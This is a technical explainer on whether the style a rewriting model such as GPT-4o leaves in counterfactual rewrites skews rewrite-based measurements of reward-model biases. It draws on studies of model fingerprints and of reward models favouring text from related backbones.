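# Shared stylistic fingerprints between rewriting models and reward models

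## What does a rewrite-based test of a reward model measure?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, that estimates how good the response is. Developers use rewards to train language models, so the habits a reward model scores highly tend to appear in the models they release. It is rarely obvious which habits these are, but one way to find out is to have a language model rewrite responses so that a single attribute changes, such as length or sentiment, and compare the rewards before and after. However, the rewriting model, or rewriter, also leaves its own style on the text. If the reward model scores that style higher, perhaps because both models were developed from the same earlier model, part of the measured effect comes from the rewriter's style rather than the changed attribute.

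### How developers make a reward model

Today's reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people choose between responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from which it normally predicts the next token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to turn such a model into a reward model: developers attach a small linear layer, the head, which converts the hidden state at the last token into a single score. The language model underneath is the backbone. Developers then fine-tune the whole on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen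 response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_c)\, -\, r(x,\,y_r))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability, and a reward of −5.2 on its own does not indicate quality. Any test of what a reward model rewards therefore has to compare scores.

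*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical reward model, which adds a linear predictor to the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and is trained in a single pass over human preference pairs. The predictor is tiny next to the 72-billion-parameter backbone, so nearly all the computation that produces the score happens in the backbone. The choice of backbones is also narrow. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models. All ten descend from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and their scores differed systematically between the two families.

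A language model without a scoring head can also grade responses when prompted to compare two answers and give a verdict, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge. Findings about LLM judges may not hold for reward models, because judges give their verdicts as text and often have no special training in grading.

### Why average rewards mislead

A reward can have unintended consequences. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, this signal scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs to the same problem without those words.

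That comparison was enough to identify the source of the problem. However, it could not isolate the effect of the word "goblin", because an answer that mentions goblins is probably more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have been what was rewarded.

The same weakness affects any comparison of averages. Let $W$ be 1 if a response has the attribute of interest and 0 if it does not, and let $R$ be the reward. The obvious measure is

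$$E[R \mid W = 1] - E[R \mid W = 0],$$

the average reward of responses with the attribute minus the average of those without. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this the naive method and illustrate its flaw with a dataset in which the negative responses also tend to have more typos. Some invented numbers show how far it can go wrong. Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment entirely but deducts 2 points for typos, and suppose typos occur in 60% of the negative responses and 10% of the positive ones. Positive responses then lose 0.2 points on average and negative ones 1.2. The naive method reports that positive sentiment is worth a full point, when its true worth is zero. Collecting more data does not help, because the typos are just as unevenly spread in a larger sample.

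What the researcher wants is a counterfactual pair: two responses to the same prompt that differ in the attribute and in nothing else. Statisticians write the two members as potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the attribute and $Y(0)$ without it. For a prompt $X$, the average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE} = E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))].$$

The same difference, averaged only over responses that had the attribute to begin with, is the average treatment effect on the treated. Averaged over those that lacked it, it is the effect on the untreated:

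$$\text{ATT} = E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 1]$$

$$\text{ATU} = E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 0]$$

The ATE is the average of the ATT and the ATU, weighted by the share of responses in each group. The ATT and ATU can differ widely. Suppose 40% of the responses in a dataset are long and mostly answer hard questions, where the extra detail raises the score by 1 point. The rest are short answers to easy questions, where padding would lower the score by half a point. The ATT of length is then 1, the ATU is −0.5, and the ATE is 0.1, which describes neither group. Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the quantities to agree, and advise choosing the one that fits the question.

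### The RATE procedure

A dataset contains only one response from each counterfactual pair, the one someone actually wrote. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) uses a language model to write the other.

The procedure starts with responses labeled for the attribute. People may have written them, as with film reviews, or a language model may have generated them. The rewriter, OpenAI's GPT-4o in all these experiments, then receives each response with an instruction to reverse the attribute. For sentiment, the instruction was "Adjust this response so it's {W}, but change *nothing* else", with the desired sentiment in place of {W}. The wording took some trial and error. For example, GPT-4o often answered originals that were questions, so the instruction had to forbid this.

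The reward model scores both texts. The average difference between originals and rewrites, always taken as the text with the attribute minus the text without it, is the single-rewrite estimate. It would equal the treatment effect if GPT-4o really changed nothing else. Since it does change other things, RATE adds a step: the rewriter takes its own rewrite and turns the attribute back. The double-rewrite estimate is the average difference between the rewrites and these rewrites of rewrites, and the originals drop out of the calculation. Writing $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$, the two differences for an original that has the attribute are

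$$\text{single: } R(x, y) - R(x, \text{Re}(y, 0))$$

$$\text{double: } R(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(x, \text{Re}(y, 0))$$

and their averages estimate the ATT. Originals without the attribute go through the mirror image of this and give the ATU.

This example shows the steps for one attribute, positive sentiment, using a short response from a dataset of assistant conversations and scores from the reward model ArmoRM.

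| Text | Sentiment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "Potatoes, tomatoes, greens, herbs, eggplant, and okra are popular choices." | positive | 0.10898 |
| Rewrite: the same list, but "are unpopular choices." | negative | 0.08953 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite: the same list, but "offer unique and exciting options!" | positive | 0.10735 |

The single-rewrite difference is 0.10898 − 0.08953 = 0.01945, and the double-rewrite difference is 0.10735 − 0.08953 = 0.01782. The gap is small here, but the third line shows that GPT-4o, when asked to restore the positive tone, wrote a new positive sentence with an exclamation mark instead of going back to "popular choices".

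Other rewrites make larger unintended changes. One original in the same dataset is a request for the user to clarify what "task rabbit" means. Instructed to make it positive, GPT-4o wrote a cheerful explanation of the Task Rabbit service, and the second rewrite was still an explanation. The single-rewrite difference is 0.03106 and the double-rewrite difference only 0.01377, presumably because the first compares an explanation with a request for clarification while the second compares two explanations. The second rewrite is meant to cancel unintended changes that appear in both texts. Reber and colleagues prove that these changes cancel on average under two assumptions about the rewriter's errors, and a test with planted typos supports them.

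On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than the double-rewrite estimate for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" often attributed to reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Two rounds of rewriting on 25,000 film reviews cost only about 60 US dollars.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses rewrites that add or remove an attribute to explain reward models, and two LLM judges grade the quality of the rewrites from 1 to 10. GPT-5-mini, one of the judges, gave direct rewriting an average of 9.38 for additions and 7.97 for removals. A more elaborate procedure, which guides the edit with evidence, averaged 9.60 and 9.32. Removing an attribute seems harder than adding one. High grades suggest that the edit itself was done well, but they do not measure how much of the rewriter's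 style was introduced with it.

### Perplexity

One candidate reason for a reward model to score a particular rewriter's prose higher is that its backbone assigns such prose a high probability. The standard measure of this is perplexity. For a text of $t$ tokens, Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, defines it as

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

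where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$ after the tokens before it. Take a text of two tokens. If a model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second, following the first, a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 4: on average the text was as hard to predict as a fair draw from four options at each step. A second model that gives the same tokens 1/4 and 1/16 has a perplexity of 8. The text is more unexpected to the second model.

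Comparing perplexity across models requires care because they split text into tokens differently. If a third model split the same text into four tokens and gave the whole text the same probability as the first model, 1/16, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4. A reward model with only a scoring head outputs no token probabilities, so researchers have to compute perplexity on its backbone.

### When two models are related

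*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which the model that generates text and the model that evaluates it can be related. They may be the same model, one may inherit from the other, or both may belong to the same family, such as different sizes or versions of GPT. Models in the same family have a similar architecture and largely overlapping training data. Li and colleagues designed this scheme for LLM judges, and it needs two adjustments for reward models.

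The first concerns whether the rewriter and the reward model are the same model. They never quite are, because a reward model has a scoring head and has gone through further training. The closest case is a rewriter that is the reward model's own backbone. *SteerRM* (2026), a work on removing biases from reward models, lists a reward model whose backbone is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also does the rewriting, the reward model was trained directly from the rewriter. If a larger Llama does it, the two only belong to the same family. Another reward model on the list was trained from Google's gemma-2-2b-it, and neither Llama rewriter would be related to it.

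The other adjustment is to inheritance, which Li and colleagues define to include training on another model's outputs. Here it is better to separate descent through the weights from a link through training data, which is looser and much more common. For example, Reber and colleagues tested a reward model called FsfairX. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), its backbone is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it does not descend from the rewriter, GPT-4o. But its training data include UltraFeedback, a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4 graded every response. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*UltraFeedback*, 2023) drew those 255,864 responses from a pool of 17 models, including GPT-4. FsfairX may therefore have learned some of GPT-4's preferences without sharing any weights with it, though it is hard to say how much. As a precaution, Cui and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same series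 so that no single style would be associated with high quality.

A rewriter's style distorts a measured effect only if three conditions hold. First, rewrites must carry a stylistic fingerprint, meaning regularities of wording, format and content that let a classifier identify which model wrote a text. Second, the reward model must score text with that fingerprint higher than equally good text without it, and by a larger margin when the rewriter is related to the reward model. Third, this advantage must not fully cancel when one score is subtracted from the other to produce the estimate. In a single-rewrite estimate, only one of the two texts comes from the rewriter, so nothing offsets the advantage. In a double-rewrite estimate, both texts do, so only the difference between their advantages remains.

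## Do rewrites carry the style of the model that wrote them?

There is strong evidence that language models leave a stylistic fingerprint on text they write from scratch. They may leave less of one when they rewrite someone else's text, especially if they are told to change only one attribute. The evidence on rewrites is more limited, but it suggests that the strength of the fingerprint depends largely on how much of the text the model changes.

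### Fingerprints in text written from scratch

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned a classifier to identify which model wrote a response, using 10,000 responses from each model for training and another 1,000 from each for testing. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if the five models wrote alike.

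Four smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) were almost as easy to tell apart. A classifier identified the right model 96.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its accuracy was 87.3% on their base versions, which have not been trained as assistants. Related models are harder to separate. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%. The 14B and 32B versions were the most alike. A classifier choosing between those two was right only 63.1% of the time.

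The fingerprint depends little on the prompts or the sampling method. A classifier trained on responses to one set of prompts still reached 92.4% accuracy on responses to WildChat, a collection of real user requests. Classifiers were only slightly better than chance at detecting whether two responses from the same Llama model came from different sampling methods, with a best accuracy of 59.6% compared with 50% by chance.

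Sun and colleagues altered the texts in various ways and trained classifiers on the altered versions to find out which features of the texts carry the fingerprint. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four open assistant models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
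| Words also shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Only formatting kept | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |

Most of the fingerprint remains when the words are shuffled, so much of it must lie in which words a model uses and how often. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy on the chat models. Its strongest cues for GPT-4o included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while those for Claude included "according to" and "based on". Layout also helps identify the model. With every word replaced by a placeholder, a classifier still reached 73.1% accuracy from the pattern of headings, lists and bold text.

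Instructions about length and formatting do not remove the fingerprint. Accuracy in identifying which model wrote a response was still 93.0% when Sun and colleagues told the four open assistant models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones are no harder to identify. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) had seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b, write about financial risk. A classifier using only counts of words and word pairs identified the right model 98.7% of the time.

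### What a paraphrase leaves of the source

In the paraphrasing row of the table, classifiers identified the original source 91.4% of the time, even though GPT-4o mini had reworded every response. This shows that traces of the source survive paraphrasing, but it does not measure how much of its own style GPT-4o mini added. GPT-4o mini paraphrased the texts of all five models, so any style it added is present in all five groups and cannot help a classifier tell them apart. It could have imposed its own phrasing on every sentence, and accuracy would remain high as long as something of the source was left.

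Armstrong shows that a classifier's results depend heavily on its training data. A classifier trained on the original financial texts scored 98.7% on such texts, but 53.1% after a model from another family paraphrased them and 29.0% after they were rewritten in the style of company filings. When the training data included rewritten texts, a classifier based on character sequences scored between 99.3% and 99.8%. Rewriting had removed or buried many of the original cues to the source, but the rewrites still differed systematically by source. Sun and colleagues also trained on paraphrased text, which helps to explain their high figure.

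Part of what survives a rewrite is content. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to describe the same images, then had two small Qwen2.5 models paraphrase the captions. Accuracy in attributing the paraphrases to the original model stayed above 95%. It was still 92.9% when they reduced each caption to a list of keywords. Gemini tends to mention the camera angle and Claude the lighting, and a paraphrase that keeps the meaning has to keep these details.

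A rewrite may therefore carry the source's fingerprint in what it covers and the rewriter's in how it is worded. The original also carries the source's fingerprint, so comparing the two texts should largely cancel it out. The rewriter's fingerprint is the one that could distort a measured effect.

### The rewriter's own trace

A test for the rewriter's style must include the rewriter among the possible answers. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues ran such a test with older models in *A Ship of Theseus* (2023). They trained classifiers to tell apart human writers and six language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2. Those two models then paraphrased new texts from all seven sources. The researchers scored the classifiers' answers twice, once with the original author as the correct answer and once with the paraphraser.

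On unaltered texts, the best authorship classifier had an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. After ChatGPT paraphrased the texts, the score fell by 57.1% if the original author counted as correct, but by 6.9% if ChatGPT did. For news articles, the two scores were 0.26 and 0.65. In most of the apparent errors, the classifier attributed the text to the model that had paraphrased it, and the same happened with PaLM 2.

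ChatGPT's paraphrases seem to have moved texts towards ChatGPT's style in particular. Paraphrasing might instead have only destroyed the source's style, leaving classifiers to choose ChatGPT by default, but a comparison with Dipper, a specialized paraphrasing model that was not among the seven sources, makes this unlikely. After Dipper paraphrased the texts, the classifier also had trouble identifying the original author, but its wrong answers were spread much more evenly.

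Most of the drop in F1 score came with the first paraphrase by ChatGPT. With the original author as the correct answer, the score was 0.33 after one paraphrase, 0.31 after two and 0.29 after three. This suggests that text rewritten twice contains about as much of the rewriter's style as text rewritten once.

However, Tripto and colleagues told the models to paraphrase the whole text at a similar length, which encourages them to reword every sentence. A model told to reverse the sentiment and leave the rest alone should change less, and probably leaves a weaker trace of its own style.

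### How the trace grows with editing

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured the extent of editing with an edit ratio. This is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. In the example about vegetables in the previous section, the first rewrite replaced one word out of ten ("popular" with "unpopular"), an edit ratio of 10%. Compared with the original, the rewrite of that rewrite ends in "offer unique and exciting options!" instead of "are popular choices". That takes five changes, and the longer text has twelve words, so the edit ratio is 42%.

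Three open models, Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b, edited 1,000 human-written documents under 31 instructions, which produced 273,420 edited texts for the analysis. Shan and colleagues ran these through EditLens, a detector that scores the extent of AI involvement in each text. The table shows how often EditLens detected that a text had been edited, and how often it scored a text high enough to look fully AI-generated.

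| Edit ratio | Number of texts | Recognized as edited | Looked fully generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 6,416 | 46.8% | 0.1% |
| 20–40% | 25,789 | 88.0% | 2.8% |
| 40–60% | 96,223 | 96.1% | 17.5% |
| 60–80% | 141,718 | 98.9% | 38.6% |
| Over 80% | 3,274 | 97.5% | 47.0% |

More than half of the lightest edits passed as human writing, but almost none did once a model had changed over 40% of the words. A rewriter that follows an instruction to edit as little as possible should therefore leave much less of its style in the text.

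Models do not always follow such instructions, though. Shan and colleagues gave every instruction in three versions, with target edit ratios of 30%, 50% and 70%. About a third of the texts should have had an edit ratio near 30%, but only 12% were below 40%, and more than half were above 60%.

The kind of edit also matters. After a request to fix spelling and grammar, 41.7% of the texts scored in the human range, compared with 4.4% after requests to change the tone and 3.9% after requests to add detail. Tests of reward models usually change attributes such as sentiment and length, which are more like tone and detail than spelling. A rewriter that lengthens a text has to write new sentences, and the original doesn't determine their wording.

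A second detector, *MixDetect* (2026), gives similar results. It multiplies the share of words that AI editing affected by the average strength of those edits. A light edit to half the words (strength 0.2) and a complete replacement of a tenth of them (strength 1) both score 0.1. The score rises when a model edits a text further but hardly changes when one person edits another's writing, so it is not just a measure of how much a text was revised.

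Both detectors show that a model edited a text, but they do not identify which one. The trace seems to differ between editing models. EditLens scored 40.4% of Llama's edits as fully generated, compared with 29.1% of Qwen's and 11.5% of gpt-oss-120b's. All three models received the same documents and instructions.

A model's edits can also move a text away from the style the model uses when writing from scratch. Shan and colleagues found that generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that its words were spread more evenly. Editing increased variety by only 0.24 standard deviations and lowered entropy by 0.28. They also report a steep fall in the share of content words as the main mark of editing, but this is doubtful because their own breakdown shows small rises for seven of the eight types of edit.

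These results seem to conflict with those of Tripto and colleagues, whose classifiers learned ChatGPT's style from text it generated and then recognized that style in its paraphrases. The methods may explain the difference. Tripto and colleagues' classifiers had access to the words themselves and had to pick the closest of seven authors, while Shan and colleagues compared texts using 14 summary measures that do not capture individual words. Yet the use of individual words changes a great deal. In the edited texts, "notably" was 27 times as frequent as in human writing, and "consequently" was about 21 times as frequent.

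### GPT-4o's habits in RATE's rewrites

The rewrites that Reber and colleagues published with RATE show such a trace in a test of reward models. They print ten examples of sentiment rewrites from HH-RLHF, the dataset of assistant conversations that includes the vegetable example. Two of GPT-4o's rewrites open with "Certainly!", but none of the ten originals do. One is the explanation of Task Rabbit that replaced a request for clarification. In the other, GPT-4o changed the opening "Alright. One great example of a seafood soup is the bouillabaisse" to "Certainly! Bouillabaisse is a wonderful example".

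"Certainly" is one of the words that Sun and colleagues found characteristic of GPT-4o, and both groups used the August 2024 version of the model. GPT-4o might have added "Certainly!" to carry out the instruction, since both rewrites were meant to make the text more positive and the word is a cheerful way to begin. But when asked to make the soup answer negative again, GPT-4o kept the opening and wrote "Certainly! Bouillabaisse is a disappointing example". This makes a habit more likely, because the word no longer suited the sentiment.

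Ten examples are far too few to estimate how common this is, and some of the others show almost no trace of GPT-4o's style. In one original, a cigarette "is the equivalent to about 1 cigarette a day". GPT-4o's positive version adds only the word "enjoying" and keeps the odd logic and clumsy grammar.

Other changes tidy the text. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. In a forum answer about computer storage, it changed "Pros for ssd's" to "Pros for SSDs" while lengthening the text, and kept the correction when it shortened the text again. ArmoRM scored the original 0.134 and the final version 0.163.

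A second rewrite restores the original sentiment, so rewards should return to where they started if GPT-4o changed nothing else. On HH-RLHF, the distribution of ArmoRM's rewards after two rewrites differed visibly from that of the originals, so GPT-4o had made other changes that affected the rewards. This comparison does not show how much of the difference came from style and how much from corrected typos or altered content.

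### Style that models share

A model can also acquire another model's fingerprint through training data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on responses by Llama and another on responses by Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time. Both copies started from the same weights, so the difference must come from their training data.

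Sun and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, fine-tuning the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT-generated dialogues. Accuracy in telling the two models' outputs apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In these experiments, the fine-tuning texts shaped a model's style more than its starting weights did.

A model's style thus doesn't depend only on the base model it was trained from. A Qwen model fine-tuned on Llama's responses may write much like Llama. If it were the rewriter, a Llama-based reward model might respond to its style as it would to a Llama model's, though whether reward models favor text from related models is a separate question.

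Training on other models' outputs may also be one reason different families resemble each other. Sun and colleagues added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five chat models, trained a classifier on five of the six, and had it attribute the sixth model's texts to one of those five. With Grok left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's texts to ChatGPT. It also attributed most of Claude's and Gemini's texts to ChatGPT when each was left out, but 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4, which was trained on a large amount of synthetic text.

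A classifier given examples of both Grok and ChatGPT told them apart 97.7% of the time, so Grok has a fingerprint of its own. The figure for Grok means only that ChatGPT's fingerprint was the closest of the five alternatives.

Shan and colleagues compared models with human writers and found stylistic traits that the models share. Using only their 14 measures, a simple classifier distinguished human texts from those of eight open models with 91.7% accuracy. Varied vocabulary and high entropy were among the most useful signs for nearly every model and type of text. The shared traits are weaker in some recent models, where accuracy was 79.5% for gpt-oss-120b alone, 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini.

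A rewriter's style is therefore partly shared with many other models and partly its own. If the originals are film reviews written by people, almost any rewriter may add some of the shared style, and replacing GPT-4o with a Llama model would mainly change the style specific to the rewriter. If a language model wrote the originals, they already contain much of the shared style.

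## Do reward models score text from related models higher?

Reward models seem to score text from related models higher, but only slightly, and the evidence comes mainly from one study. It found that reward models rank answers by their own backbone a little higher than other reward models do. A second study found that rewards vary with how typical a text is of particular language models, but its detailed results show no consistent advantage for the reward model's own backbone. In a third, reward models greatly overrated a language model unrelated to any of them. All three studies used answers written from scratch, so none measured how reward models score rewrites.

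The main difficulty in such tests is telling a preference for related text apart from a difference in quality. If a Qwen-based reward model scores Qwen's answers higher than Llama's, Qwen may have written better answers. One remedy is to score the same texts with a second reward model that has a different backbone. Better writing should raise the scores from both reward models, whereas a preference for related text should raise only those from the Qwen-based one.

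### Ranking the same answers with different reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models that scored the answers were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, Qwen2.5 Instruct, or Tulu 3, a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable, because a score of 5 may be near the top of one model's range and near the bottom of another's. Malik and colleagues therefore used each reward model's scores to rank the eight answers to each prompt from best to worst. They then averaged the ranks over all prompts and inverted them, so a higher value means a higher reward.

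As a hypothetical example, suppose Tulu's answers are rather weak and rank 5.8th out of eight on average with Qwen-based reward models, but 5.5th with Tulu-based ones. Both groups rank Tulu's answers below the middle, so neither favors them in absolute terms. But the Tulu-based group ranks the same answers 0.3 places higher, and the quality of the answers alone cannot explain that difference.

Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than the other two groups did, and the same was true of Llama-based reward models with Llama's answers and Qwen-based ones with Qwen's. Malik and colleagues describe the preference as slight but statistically significant, and show its size only in a bar chart.

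A reward model's preference data could produce the same pattern, so Malik and colleagues also split the results by training data. They used the Tulu preference mix, about 270,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4o had compared, and a collection of 80,000 pairs from Skywork, a developer of reward models. Reward models trained on the Tulu data ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on the Skywork data did, as expected, since the Tulu data include responses written by a Tulu model. But reward models trained on the same dataset still preferred their own backbone's answers, so the backbone seems to have a separate effect.

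The Tulu results also show that relatedness is a matter of degree. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Tulu-based and Llama-based reward models still leaned towards the answers of their closer relative, so shared pretraining is not all that matters. A Llama-based reward model may therefore respond differently to two rewriters that both descend from Llama.

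However, ranks omit the size of a change in reward. An answer can move up one place whether its reward rose by 0.01 or by 3 points. A rewrite-based test measures differences in reward, so the ranks do not show how large an error to expect in those differences.

Differences in ability could also explain part of the preference. The best Qwen-based reward model trained on both datasets picked the correct answer to 71.6% of the math problems in RewardBench 2, compared with 61.7% for the Llama-based one and 57.9% for one based on an early version of Tulu. Qwen models are also strong at math. If Qwen answers more questions correctly, and Qwen-based reward models are better at recognizing correct answers, those reward models will rank Qwen's answers higher even without any preference for its style. This matters less if few of the 977 prompts involved math, and probably few did, since they came from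 a set of general chat requests.

Malik and colleagues found that the backbone mattered more when they used reward models for training. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, the early version, with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Its average score on nine benchmarks was initially 54.1. Two reward models built on Tulu raised this to 59.5 and 60.3. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same data and training settings, raised it only to 56.4, although it scored about 10 points higher on RewardBench 2.

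A preference for related style might contribute to this gap, but it is not an obvious explanation. Reinforcement learning depends on the reward model separating Tulu's good answers from its bad ones, and adding the same bonus to everything Tulu writes would not help with that.

### Measuring how typical a text is of one model

Malik and colleagues compared texts by author. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how closely each text matches what a given language model would likely write, regardless of its author.

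Perplexity alone is not suitable for this, because some texts are easy for every model to predict. Fein and colleagues therefore compared each model with a panel of others. They first computed the average log probability that a language model $m$ gives to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. Dividing by the length in bytes, the units in which computers store text, avoids the problem that models split text into different numbers of tokens. The panel-relative likelihood is then this value minus the median for the other models in the panel $\mathcal{P}$:

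$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \underset{p \in \mathcal{P},\, p \neq m}{\text{median}}\; s_p(y \mid x)$$

This invented example has two texts of 100 bytes each and three other models in the panel.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability per byte under $m$ | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Under the three other models | −0.70, −0.80, −0.90 | −0.25, −0.30, −0.35 |
| Median of the others | −0.80 | −0.30 |
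| Panel-relative likelihood for $m$ | 0.20 | 0 |

Model $m$ assigns text B a higher probability than text A, but so does every other model. Text A is more distinctive of $m$. The difference of 0.20 per byte adds up to 20 over 100 bytes, so $m$ assigns text A about 485 million times ($e^{20}$) the probability that the median model does.

The panel contained ten language models: four from the Qwen family, three from Llama and three from Gemma. The texts were 4,800 responses written by 24 language models, two for each of 2,400 real user requests. Five reward models scored them. Three came from Skywork's second series, which applies the same training procedure to different backbones. These three used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The fourth was a reward model that Malik and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The fifth was an older one based on DeBERTa, a small model from outside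 the three families.

For each pair of reward model and language model, Fein and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between reward and panel-relative likelihood. This statistic compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Most of the correlations were weak. Each reward model's correlations averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, though every model had at least one of roughly 0.2 or more. The largest was 0.37. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate that this kind of typicality is associated with about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average and 14% for the largest correlation. Significant correlations remained when Fein and colleagues changed the panel, replaced the median with the mean, or measured length in tokens or characters.

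### Do the correlations follow the backbone?

The individual correlations can show whether reward models favor related styles. Averaging their absolute values hides this, because a correlation of −0.2 then counts the same as one of 0.2. The table shows each reward model's own backbone in bold.

| Language model | Llama-based (Allen Institute) | Llama-based (Skywork) | Qwen3-8B-based (Skywork) | Qwen3-0.6B-based (Skywork) | DeBERTa-based |
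|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | **0.11** | **0.19** | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | **0.06** | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | **−0.05** | 0.04 |
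| Gemma-3-12b-it | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Three of the four reward models whose backbone is in the panel correlate positively with it, and the fourth correlates slightly negatively. This might reflect a mild preference for the backbone's style. But all five reward models have their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including the two based on Llama and the one based on DeBERTa, so a shared backbone doesn't explain that result.

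The correlations also don't have a consistent sign within a family. Skywork's Llama-based reward model has a correlation of 0.19 with Llama 3.1 but about −0.2 with both Llama 2 models. Its correlations average −0.07 over the three Llama models and 0.09 over the four Qwen models. The reward model based on Qwen3-0.6B has correlations ranging from −0.20 to 0.37 with the Qwen models.

The fairest comparison is between Skywork's two 8-billion-parameter reward models, which share a training procedure and scored the same texts. As with the ranks, differences in text quality should affect both. The Llama-based model has a correlation of 0.19 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.08 with Qwen3-8B, a difference of 0.11. If each reward model favored its own backbone, this difference should be smaller or reversed for the Qwen-based model, but its correlations are 0.17 and 0.06, also a difference of 0.11.

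Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model biased towards its own backbone's style may give a language model inflated rewards. Their results make style-related rewards plausible in general, but this comparison shows no sign that the backbone determines which style the reward model favours.

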